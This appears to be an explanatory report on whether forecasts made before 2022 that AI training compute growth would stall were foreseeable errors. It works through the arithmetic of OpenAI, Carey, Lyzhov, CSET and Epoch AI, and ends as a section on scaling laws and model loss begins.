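# Signals before 2022 that pointed toward a surge in AI investment

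## What grew after 2022, and what counts as an early signal

In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language. Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) has risen steeply since. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which run much of the world's data-center capacity, plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, and the total includes some that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 figure at nearly three times the 2024 figure.

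Before ChatGPT, several researchers had forecast that the computing power behind the largest AI models would soon stop growing so fast, mainly because of its cost. Whether a careful outsider could have known better before 2022, and from what evidence, depends first on what "AI spending" means. The cost of building the largest model and the total money going into AI are different quantities with different histories.

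### Compute and its price

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. A training run is the single computation that sets those values. Computers repeatedly feed the network examples, measure its errors and adjust the values to reduce them. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs these operations.

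Developers pay for compute whether they rent chips or buy them. Price-performance is the number of operations that one dollar buys. An identity follows from the definitions:

> compute in a run = dollars spent × operations per dollar

The identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything, but it can be used to show which factor a forecast depends on. Anyone who expects compute to stop growing must also expect budgets to stop growing, price-performance to stop improving, or both to slow.

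In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour and achieves 15 to 35 percent of that peak during the main training phase. At $2 an hour and 25 percent of peak, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁵.

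Growth rates multiply in the same way. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates implies that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. Epoch's direct measurement of compute, for the most advanced language models since 2020, is fivefold a year. The periods differ, so the close match is partly luck, but higher spending accounts for far more of the growth than better chips do.

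For a developer that owns its chips, a longer version is handier:

> compute in a run = hardware budget × speed per dollar × run length × utilization

The first two terms give the machines' combined peak speed, run length is how long they work, and utilization is the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies the same arithmetic to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that did much to start the current era of AI. Two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, ran for five and a half days at an assumed third of their peak speed. That comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a direct count of the network's operations gave nearly the same answer. The run would now cost a little over a dollar at the rental prices above.

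Epoch AI has broken down the growth in compute for the largest training runs since 2018. In a typical year, chips became 1.4 times as fast, developers used 1.7 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.5 times as long. Utilization rose only slightly. A count of chip purchases misses the effect of longer runs. A developer could get 50% more compute each year from the same machines by running them longer, at least until the runs became too long to be practical.

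### The trend of 2018 and the slower one of 2022

*AI and compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, is the starting point for most later argument about the subject. OpenAI estimated the compute used to train well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself to play Go. Compute in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts quotes, and both figures still circulate.) Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period.

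OpenAI put most of the growth down to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and "being willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". In terms of the identity, spending was rising. It was still small, as OpenAI believed the hardware used for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought absolute limits were still far away because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

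Within two months of OpenAI describing this growth in compute, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long it could last. Lyzhov (2021) later argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that the growth had ended around the time OpenAI described it.

The best measurement from before ChatGPT comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, February 2022). The paper covered 123 notable systems, compared with the 15 OpenAI had used, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. For the largest models, which it treated as a separate group starting in late 2015, the doubling time was about ten months. That estimate is based on only 16 models, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 17 months.

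These doubling times imply very different annual growth. Compute grows more than elevenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.4 months, fourfold if it doubles every six months, and only 2.3-fold if it doubles every ten months.

OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues reached very different estimates because they covered different years, not because they counted differently. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had covered, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Their preferred explanation is that around 2015 a few large companies began to pay for projects 10 to 100 times bigger than ordinary research projects. A single trend line through the ordinary projects and then the huge ones is very steep because it includes this one-time jump in funding. On this account, the huge projects grew more slowly after the jump. Sevilla and colleagues held this view tentatively and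 allowed that the apparent slower growth of the largest projects might be noise.

### The largest runs since 2020

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run itself cost $40 million. The smaller figure covers electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, since the owner still has the chips afterwards. By that measure, they found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

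The table follows the smaller number as far as the estimates allow. The compute figure for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, comes from OpenAI, and the other entries are outside estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the costliest run to date for the period up to July 2026.

| Run | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Who estimates it |
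|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $4.6 million | cost: Sevilla and colleagues, citing an outside estimate |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | compute: Epoch AI; cost: Cottier and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | compute: Epoch AI; cost: Epoch AI |
| Costliest run up to July 2026 | 2026 | no higher public estimate | about ten times GPT-4's | Poleg |

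Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold in a little over five years, doubling every six months or slightly less. That is much slower than the 2018 trend and clearly faster than the ten-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues had measured for the largest models, but close to their figure for AI systems in general. Epoch AI later revisited the question and also recommended growth of four to five times a year as the summary of the recent trend. Growth at the top therefore neither stalled nor rose far beyond the rates already measured.

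The 1,600-fold growth in compute is the product of about 107 times as many dollars and 15 times as many operations per dollar. This split is approximate, because the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3's final run is probably too high. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development, experiments included, at $4 million. If the final run cost $2.3 million, dollars grew about 213-fold and price-performance less than eightfold. Either way, larger budgets account for most of the growth, so a forecaster who misjudged budgets would also have misjudged compute.

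Cost estimates from before 2022 are even less reliable. Sevilla and colleagues cite $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, nearly eight times their figure for GPT-3, though by Lyzhov's count GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute. Together, these figures imply that a dollar bought eleven times as many operations in 2020 as in 2017. Chips improved much more slowly than that. At the rate Cottier and colleagues use, the gain would be a little over twofold. Either one of the estimates is far off, or they assume very different prices. An outsider in 2021 had no reliable data series showing whether the record cost of a training run was rising or falling.

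The newest figures are also uncertain because companies keep details of their training runs secret. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 starts from public statements by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Epoch AI calls those statements vague. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from Anthropic, Epoch AI had to infer the compute from benchmark scores, and it labels the result, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as low-precision. As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run with a public estimate, though surely not the largest that anyone had started. In May, SpaceX disclosed in an investor filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Grok 5 was in training at its newest data center.

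### Total AI investment is a different quantity

Final training runs are a small share of total AI investment, which also includes data centers, chips for serving users and the funding of companies. The most expensive run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at $490 million. That is about 1/1,500 of the $720 billion or more that four companies plan to spend in 2026.

Final training runs account for a small share even of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind the models it released. The rest went to experiments, producing synthetic training data and training unreleased models. Final runs took about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These figures exclude the compute used to serve users,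 and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute is probably used outside the leading developers.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The SpaceX filing describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, more than twice the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by late 2025 the largest data center could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Its owner could use that capacity for one enormous run, many small ones, or answering customers' questions, so a larger data center does not necessarily mean a larger training run.

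So either quantity can grow without the other, at least for some years. In 2018 the largest training runs were such a small share of the total that they could have kept growing tenfold a year for a while without visibly affecting it. OpenAI pointed out at the time that most neural-network compute already went into using models, so companies could switch some of their existing chips to training.

Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025, yet its spending on compute was growing about threefold a year, by Epoch AI's later estimate. Someone who had correctly predicted a pause in OpenAI's largest runs would have learned almost nothing from it about the boom in data centers.

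Over a longer period, spending on the largest training runs and total AI investment do constrain each other. A run that costs tens of millions of dollars needs a cluster that costs hundreds of millions, and somebody has to expect a return on the cluster. But a forecast that the largest runs would stall has to be judged by the record of those runs, however many data centers Amazon builds. Likewise, research on how models improve with size mainly helps show whether a bigger run is worth paying for, while the chip maker Nvidia's data center revenue is evidence about total investment and reveals little about any single run.

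### What counts as evidence from before the surge

A signal counts as early if it dates from before 2022. Material from the eleven months between that cut-off and ChatGPT's release is still useful as a record of how informed people read the older evidence. For example, Sevilla and colleagues published a paper in February 2022 in which nearly all the systems are older. They were plainly puzzled by the slow growth of the largest models. They did not know the cause, but the possibilities they listed were the global chip shortage, the difficulty of building such large systems, limited budgets, and companies keeping their biggest models to themselves.

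When is a failed forecast a foreseeable error, and when is it a genuine surprise? Calling it foreseeable requires three things:

1. The evidence against the forecast was public at the time.
2. It bore on the particular assumption that failed.
3. Fairly weighed, it was stronger than the public evidence on the other side.

The first condition rules out contracts, internal budgets and private letters that came to light only later. They can help explain what happened, but an outsider could not have used them. The second condition is easy to neglect. Proof that language models were getting better doesn't show that any company would pay a hundred times more for one. If a forecaster misjudged willingness to pay, evidence about quality could have corrected the mistake only when combined with an argument about profit. The third condition is the hardest to meet, since nearly any outcome has some earlier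 fact that points to it.

The compute trend OpenAI published in 2018 shows how these conditions apply. It was public, and it described exponential growth in the right quantity, the compute used in the largest training runs. But by 2021 Lyzhov had publicly pointed out that the record had risen by less than one doubling in three years, when the trend called for about ten. A fair reader in 2021 therefore had good reason to discount the trend. If it was a foreseeable error to predict that year that compute would level off, that must be because of other evidence.

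Judgments of this kind are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. This happens partly because people remember their earlier opinions as closer to the truth than they were. A prediction written down at the time is therefore better evidence than even an honest recollection, since its date and wording are fixed and it often includes the doubts its author had. Written predictions do not remove the bias entirely, because people look for the ones that came true, so the failed predictions have to be counted too.

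The trend that *AI and compute* described did not continue, although the publication's best-known sentence about the future, that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", reads after 2022 like a correct call. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used more than a hundred million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4 used about 2,400 times as much.

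## Why forecasters expected AI compute growth to stall

Forecasts of a stall all started from the observation that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing far faster than its price was falling. The cost of those runs was therefore rising, and nobody can pay ten times more every year for long. To estimate when growth would stall, a forecaster needed the current cost of the largest run, the growth rate of compute, the rate at which its price was falling, and a limit on what anyone would pay.

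Suppose that compute in the largest run grows tenfold every *a* years and that the price of an operation falls tenfold every *b* years. Then

> years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ starting cost) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases between the starting cost and the ceiling, and the bracket is the number of tenfold increases in cost per year. Mistakes about the starting cost or the ceiling therefore matter much less than mistakes about growth. If costs rise tenfold a year, a forecaster who sets the ceiling ten times too low gets the date wrong by one year, whereas halving the number in the bracket doubles the time left.

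### Carey's limit of 3.5 to 10 years

Carey made this calculation in July 2018, starting with AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, though DeepMind also used it for other projects. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public prices would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google paid a tenth of the public price, which puts the final run at about $3 million and the whole project, including experiments, at $3 million to $10 million. Carey used the $10 million figure in the calculation.

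Carey used OpenAI's original estimate that compute was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold in a little under a year. The price of compute had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run but only every twelve years recently, and Carey used these two rates as a range. Carey based the $20 billion ceiling for companies on the research budgets of Amazon and Google, which had spent $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion in 2017. The ceiling for governments was 1 percent of US GDP, or $200 billion. The Manhattan Project had cost about that share of GDP at its peak, and the Apollo program about half that share.

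On these inputs, the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years:

> company: log₁₀($20 billion ÷ $10 million) = 3.30, so 3.7 to 4.6 years
>
> government: log₁₀($200 billion ÷ $10 million) = 4.30, so 4.9 to 6.0 years

New kinds of chips might make compute 1,000 times cheaper, beyond ordinary progress. That would allow three more tenfold increases, or about 3.4 to 4.2 more years of growth. Carey's overall range is 3.5 to 10 years, where the low end assumes a company using slowly improving chips and the high end assumes a government using chips that improve dramatically.

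Carey's notes correctly calculate that compute takes 0.969 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly use 0.969 as the number of tenfold increases per year, which should be 1.032. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and a company reaches its ceiling after 3.5 to 4.2 years, so the conclusion still easily holds.

Carey called these figures upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected. After that, the largest runs might keep growing slowly through Moore's law, the historical pattern in which chips improve twofold about every two years. The arithmetic alone doesn't justify this last step. If a company is already spending all it can on one run, next year's run can grow only as fast as chips improve. But if growth slows while the largest run still costs a few million dollars, budgets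 could still grow a thousandfold, and the calculation doesn't determine how quickly they will.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. Carey thought this bold, since companies would have dropped out by then and a government could have kept up for at most another year. The two men differed by a year or two on when the trend would end, but both assumed it was still continuing.

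Carey's range for how fast compute prices would fall has held up best of the inputs. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost an estimated $3 million, a dollar bought roughly 19 times as many operations when xAI trained Grok 4, which is a tenfold increase about every six years. Carey's growth rate for compute has held up much less well. The trend implied that spending would reach the company ceiling in 2022 or early 2023, with a $20 billion run some 7,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's. Grok 4 reached between a third and a half of that size in 2025, at a cost Epoch AI puts at $490 million.

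Carey's post also discussed how soon compute growing at this rate might reach the level of a human brain, and many readers took OpenAI's trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, revised in February 2019, drew the opposite lesson. If compute had been growing faster than people knew, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. In drug research, spending has risen exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady, and nobody takes this as a promising sign. Garfinkel saw no reason to treat AI differently by default.

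Garfinkel's reasoning is sound, but it also applies when estimates of past growth are revised down. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues concluded that analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace of compute growth by about a factor of two. By the same reasoning, that correction should have made people more optimistic about the return on compute and about how long its growth could last.

### The plateau after 2018

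By April 2021, on Carey's figures, the largest companies should have been a year or two from their ceiling. Lyzhov showed that month that they were far below it. Lyzhov estimated the compute used by the most ambitious projects since 2018 and plotted the results on OpenAI's graph. The compute record had less than doubled since 2018. To return to the graph's trend line, somebody would have had to train a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

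Readers of the note argued about one of its data points. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to an earlier calculation. That is nearly eight times GPT-3's total, enough to roughly continue the trend. The calculation was based on 600 agents, each training for 14 days on 16 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) at half their peak speed. Lyzhov thought this was a misreading of DeepMind's announcement, in which the 14 days covered the whole group of agents, trained largely one after another. Using DeepMind's later journal article, Lyzhov counted 12 agents, 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent and a third of peak speed, and arrived at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Another reader objected that Lyzhov had confused single chips with the boards that carry several of them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²².

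The highest and lowest estimates of the same run differed by a factor of 40, and anyone who believed the highest would have seen no plateau. The lower estimates are based on better documents, and they support Lyzhov's conclusion. But in 2021, outsiders could work out how much compute the largest training runs used only by piecing together press releases and chip specifications.

One suggestion in the same discussion was that growth had stopped partly because of disruptions of supply and demand, in which case the plateau might be temporary. Sevilla and colleagues later collected some support for this. Graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021, Nvidia reportedly had trouble supplying its best AI chip, and one analyst described users waiting in line for machines that had once stood idle. But AlphaGo Zero's record had already stood for more than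 two years when the shortage began in 2020, so the shortage could not have started the plateau, though it may have prolonged it.

Another reader asked who had earned back the $5 million to $12 million that GPT-3 had cost. Research money is finite, the reader argued, so a still bigger model needs a purpose, either revenue or an experiment in which size matters. The reader thought AI would very likely pay for itself eventually, but only through highly profitable applications that people used. The cost-based forecasts estimated what a company could afford, but none had an input for the question the plateau raised, which was whether a company would find a bigger model worth buying.

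The plateau undermines the affordability argument as an explanation for the slowdown. Carey's ceiling for a company was 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Growth slowed long before spending came near that ceiling, so the ceiling cannot have caused the slowdown. If the largest run still cost only a few million dollars, lack of money was a poor reason to expect the next ones to stay small. The two posts therefore conflict, although a reader in 2021 could have combined them into a simple story in which growth had been unsustainable and had stopped as expected. Between them, the posts fed into Ajeya Cotra's 2020 spending forecast and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

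Using AlphaGo Zero as the baseline also exaggerates the plateau. In its 2024 review of the trend, Epoch AI treated AlphaGo Zero and a sibling program, AlphaGo Master, as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. After the slowdown, compute in the ten largest systems at any time grew 3.3-fold a year with both programs included and 4.2-fold without them. Compute in notable language models started from a much lower base but rose about 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, and around mid-2020 the largest of them caught up with the largest systems of any kind. The overall record therefore looked flat in 2021 even though compute had been growing very quickly in the type of model that would later matter most.

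### The price of staying on the trend

Lohn and Musser (2022) published the most detailed of the stall forecasts in January 2022 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper shares its main title, *AI and Compute*, with OpenAI's post and estimates the cost of staying on OpenAI's trendline. It measures compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Lohn and Musser priced one at about $450 on Google's TPUs, generously assuming that the chips always run at full speed.

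According to the trendline, the largest model should have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost $9.4 million when GPT-3 was released, and just over a million petaFLOPS-days and more than $450 million by the end of 2021. If prices stayed constant, one training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, in October 2022. The cost would pass that of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, a year of the Apollo program ($450 billion when scaled to today's economy) in October 2024, and the entire US GDP in June 2026.

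Falling prices would hardly help, because no plausible improvement in chips could keep up with compute use that doubled every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser found that the price of compute had barely moved since 2017. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than its predecessor at standard precision, although chips had also become faster by computing with less precise numbers. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost of the largest training run would pass US GDP in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, that would happen in May 2027.

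Lohn and Musser argued that the trend in compute growth had to break within two or three years at the latest, because continuing it would eventually make training a language model cost as much as the US GDP. They added that the trend might have broken already, though their account of this is not quite consistent. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but later that GPT-3 "fell below the curve". GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of compute, whereas staying on the trendline would have required 20,000.

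GPT-3 fell short of the trendline by a factor of five and a half, a delay of only eight months, which looks minor on a chart that covers a 600,000-fold increase. The shortfall is this small only because the trendline runs far below AlphaGo Zero, which Carey puts at 1,860 petaFLOPS-days. Doubling that figure every 3.4 months from October 2017 gives about a million by the time of GPT-3, rather than the trendline's 20,000, and GPT-3 then falls short by a factor of 300. Compute in the record run had barely grown between the two systems, so "uninterrupted" is hard to defend.

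The most accurate number in the CSET paper comes from a different calculation. Lohn and Musser used formulas that OpenAI had published in 2020 to estimate the compute needed for a model with 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable values in a network) as GPT-3. They called this model GPT-4, although no such model existed yet. Their estimate was at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 7,600 chips could supply in a year for about $200 million.

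The real GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, since Lohn and Musser were estimating the cost of a model with a particular number of parameters, and OpenAI did not have to build one that size. Even so, their paper's figure for the next big step was correct to within a factor of two, and it was about 1 percent of what Carey had thought a large company could afford.

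### Chips, and the traffic between them

Lohn and Musser saw money as only one of the obstacles, and they also estimated the number of AI chips shipped each year. About 123 million graphics processors had shipped in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's 15 percent share implied that it shipped some 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assigned them 37 percent of its units, or 28 million. Nvidia had about 80 percent of the data-center market, which made the total roughly 35 million AI chips a year. They conceded that this was too high, because data-center chips cost much more than gaming cards, so the same revenue comes from fewer chips.

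Even with this surplus of chips, a single model on the trendline at the end of 2025 would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. An error of a factor of ten in the chip count would have moved the date by about a year. Demand that doubles every 3.4 months soon exceeds any fixed supply of chips, just as it exceeds any fixed budget. With slower growth, the problem largely disappears. Lohn and Musser themselves calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3, would need 83,000 chips for a year, or 0.2 percent of their estimate of annual supply. Supply has also grown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

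Lohn and Musser thought coordination among chips was arguably the main obstacle. When a model fits on one chip, developers can give each chip a full copy and a separate slice of the data. The largest models no longer fit. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, ran on 4,480 chips. Its developers ran several copies at once, each spread over 280 chips in 35 servers, and divided every layer of the network among the eight chips in a server. The chips must constantly exchange results, and with enough of them this traffic can greatly slow the calculation. Some experts doubted that developers could split up models of GPT-3's type much further.

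This was a serious engineering argument, and unlike the two about money and chips, it doesn't depend on the 3.4-month doubling. But OpenAI had described a similar barrier in 2018. From 2014 to 2016, spreading the data over more chips brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of larger runs. New methods, such as training on much larger batches of examples at once, then raised the limit within a year or two. That precedent was a reason not to treat the limits of 2021 as permanent, though it didn't prove that they could be raised too.

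Longer training runs also avoided part of the problem because they need no additional chips. Epoch AI expects this source of growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense.

### The same calculation with a slower doubling

Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much of the CSET result comes from the growth rate. In a footnote, Lohn and Musser call $4.6 million a more accurate cost for GPT-3 than their own low estimate. The cost of that actual run, rather than the $9.4 million run the trendline called for, would have to grow 2,880-fold, or double 11.5 times, to reach the $13.25 billion cost of the Higgs search. With constant prices and the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues published a month after the CSET paper, that would take 69 months from GPT-3's release.

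| Starting cost, mid-2020 | Growth | Cost passes $13.25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $9.4 million | doubling every 3.4 months (the CSET case) | May 2023 |
| $4.6 million | doubling every 3.4 months | August 2023 |
| $9.4 million | doubling every 6 months | August 2025 |
| $4.6 million | doubling every 6 months | February 2026 |
| $4.6 million | 3.2-fold a year | April 2027 |
| $4.6 million | 2.4-fold a year | July 2029 |

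Halving the starting cost and changing the doubling time together move the date on which a training run costs more than the US GDP from 2026 to 2031. The lower starting cost delays that date by a little over three months, and the new doubling time delays it by more than two years.

The first four rows hold the price of compute constant, as the headline CSET dates do, so they still overstate the cost. A six-month doubling at 2020 prices puts the largest run of mid-2025 at more than $5 billion, about eleven times the estimate for Grok 4. The last two rows avoid this by using measured growth in cost, which already accounts for cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that cost grew about 3.2-fold a year from 2009 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 2.4-fold a year for the largest models.

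A forecaster in January 2022 could not have done this with the figure from Sevilla and colleagues, which did not yet exist, although nearly all the systems behind it were already public. But Lyzhov's note had been public for nine months, and it showed that the 3.4-month doubling no longer described the largest runs. If anything, it pointed to a much slower rate, which Sevilla and colleagues summarize as a doubling time of more than two years. That rate would put the $13.25 billion run in the 2040s.

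### What held and what failed

Carey's main claim, like Lohn and Musser's, was that AI compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Taken literally, this was correct. On the CSET trendline, a record model released in March 2023 would have used about 80 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. The claim was also safe, because almost no process can keep growing tenfold a year.

Lohn and Musser concluded that if compute could no longer grow as it had, AI progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms, better hardware and models built for particular uses. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed only a few weeks on 16 TPUs. They advised the US government to put more weight on training and attracting researchers, rather than simply trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

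This part of the forecasters' reasoning has not held up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, still describes AI progress as dominated by scale. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade ending in 2024 to larger scale. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also mattered, but developers used them alongside rapidly growing compute rather than as a substitute for it.

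The mistake was to assume that slower growth would be too slow to matter. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, and wrote that the trend would probably slow rather than end abruptly, but they never estimated the slower rate. If the doubling time had lengthened from 3.4 months to six, compute would still have grown about 1,000-fold over five years, instead of about 200,000-fold.

Their own figures for algorithms should have given them pause. Between 2012 and 2018, better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, which is about 1.7-fold a year. Lohn and Musser used this to show that algorithms could not make up for lost growth in compute. But it also means that compute could slow from tenfold a year to fourfold and remain the larger contributor. (They noted that efficiency was hard to measure and that in some fields it had briefly improved almost as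 fast as compute, so the comparison is rough.)

Lohn (2023) made much the same argument in *Scaling AI*, published in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The statistical part of the argument was solid, since a line with a bend fits the growth in compute far better than a straight one for models that approached or broke the compute record. Lohn also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's models, from about 250 days between GPT-1 and GPT-2 to about 1,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. From these signs and the seemingly shrinking gain from each extra dollar, he concluded that companies appeared more reluctant to increase their spending.

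Epoch AI's 2024 review also found that compute growth slowed around 2018, but the compute used in the largest training runs still grew about fourfold a year afterward. The slowdown alone doesn't show that companies were becoming reluctant to spend, and the cost of the largest runs was still more than doubling every year.

### A projection that started from the slower trend

In March 2022, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation but replaced the 3.5-month doubling time with the six-month doubling time from their new data. If the price of compute fell tenfold every twelve years, the fast growth could continue for about 8 years. If prices fell faster and specialized chips helped, it could continue for 12 or even 18 years. These results match what the formula gives with Carey's starting cost of $10 million and his government ceiling of $200 billion. Carey had estimated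 that a government could sustain the growth for 5 to 6 years, not counting any help from specialized chips. With the $20 billion company ceiling, the least favorable case comes to about 6.4 years, which still puts the limit in 2028.

Besiroglu and colleagues gave the 8-year case a weight of 75 percent, the 12-year case 20 percent and the 18-year case 5 percent. They then simulated 10,000 paths on which growth slides gradually from the fast rate toward that of Moore's law:

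> growth rate = fast rate^w × slow rate^(1 − w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ 2(R − 2022)²)

Here t is the year and R is the date when the fast trend ends. The weight w falls from 1 in 2022 to about 0.6 by R. If R is 2030, w is still 0.93 in 2025, so the expected slowdown has almost no effect on the first few years.

The median projection for 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, or about 8 × 10²⁵, with an interval from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The largest known training run of that year, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, six times the median and well above the interval. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, which is just over the upper end, but labels the figure speculative. Dates may explain some of the gap. If the projection refers to the start of 2025, Grok 4 had an extra half year, during which compute growing fivefold a year would more than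 double. Grok 4 would still lie outside the interval after adjusting for this.

The projection was therefore too low, even though it allowed the fast trend to run into the 2030s. At fivefold growth a year, a sixfold underestimate put it about fourteen months behind. Besiroglu and colleagues had called their numbers projections rather than predictions, meaning that they extended past trends without weighing everything else that might matter. They did not explicitly forecast spending and had no theory of why companies would pay. Replacing one growth rate was enough to bring them much closer to the outcome than the expectation of an early stall was.

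Even data from before GPT-3 would have supported a rough forecast of compute growth. Epoch AI's 2024 review fitted trends to systems released up to June 2020 and found that compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to mid-2025 gives between about 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4 falls toward the lower end of that range. The top of the range is about fifty times the bottom, and the analysts chose their definitions in 2024, when they knew the outcome. But even the lowest value is nearly 400 times GPT-3's compute.

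## Scaling laws and the return on a larger training run

The cost-based forecasts set a limit on what a company could pay for a training run but did not estimate what the company would get for the money. Research on scaling laws provided part of that estimate. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or compute. If the formula holds, a developer can roughly predict the error of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

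### How researchers measure a scaling law

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text outside the training data, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

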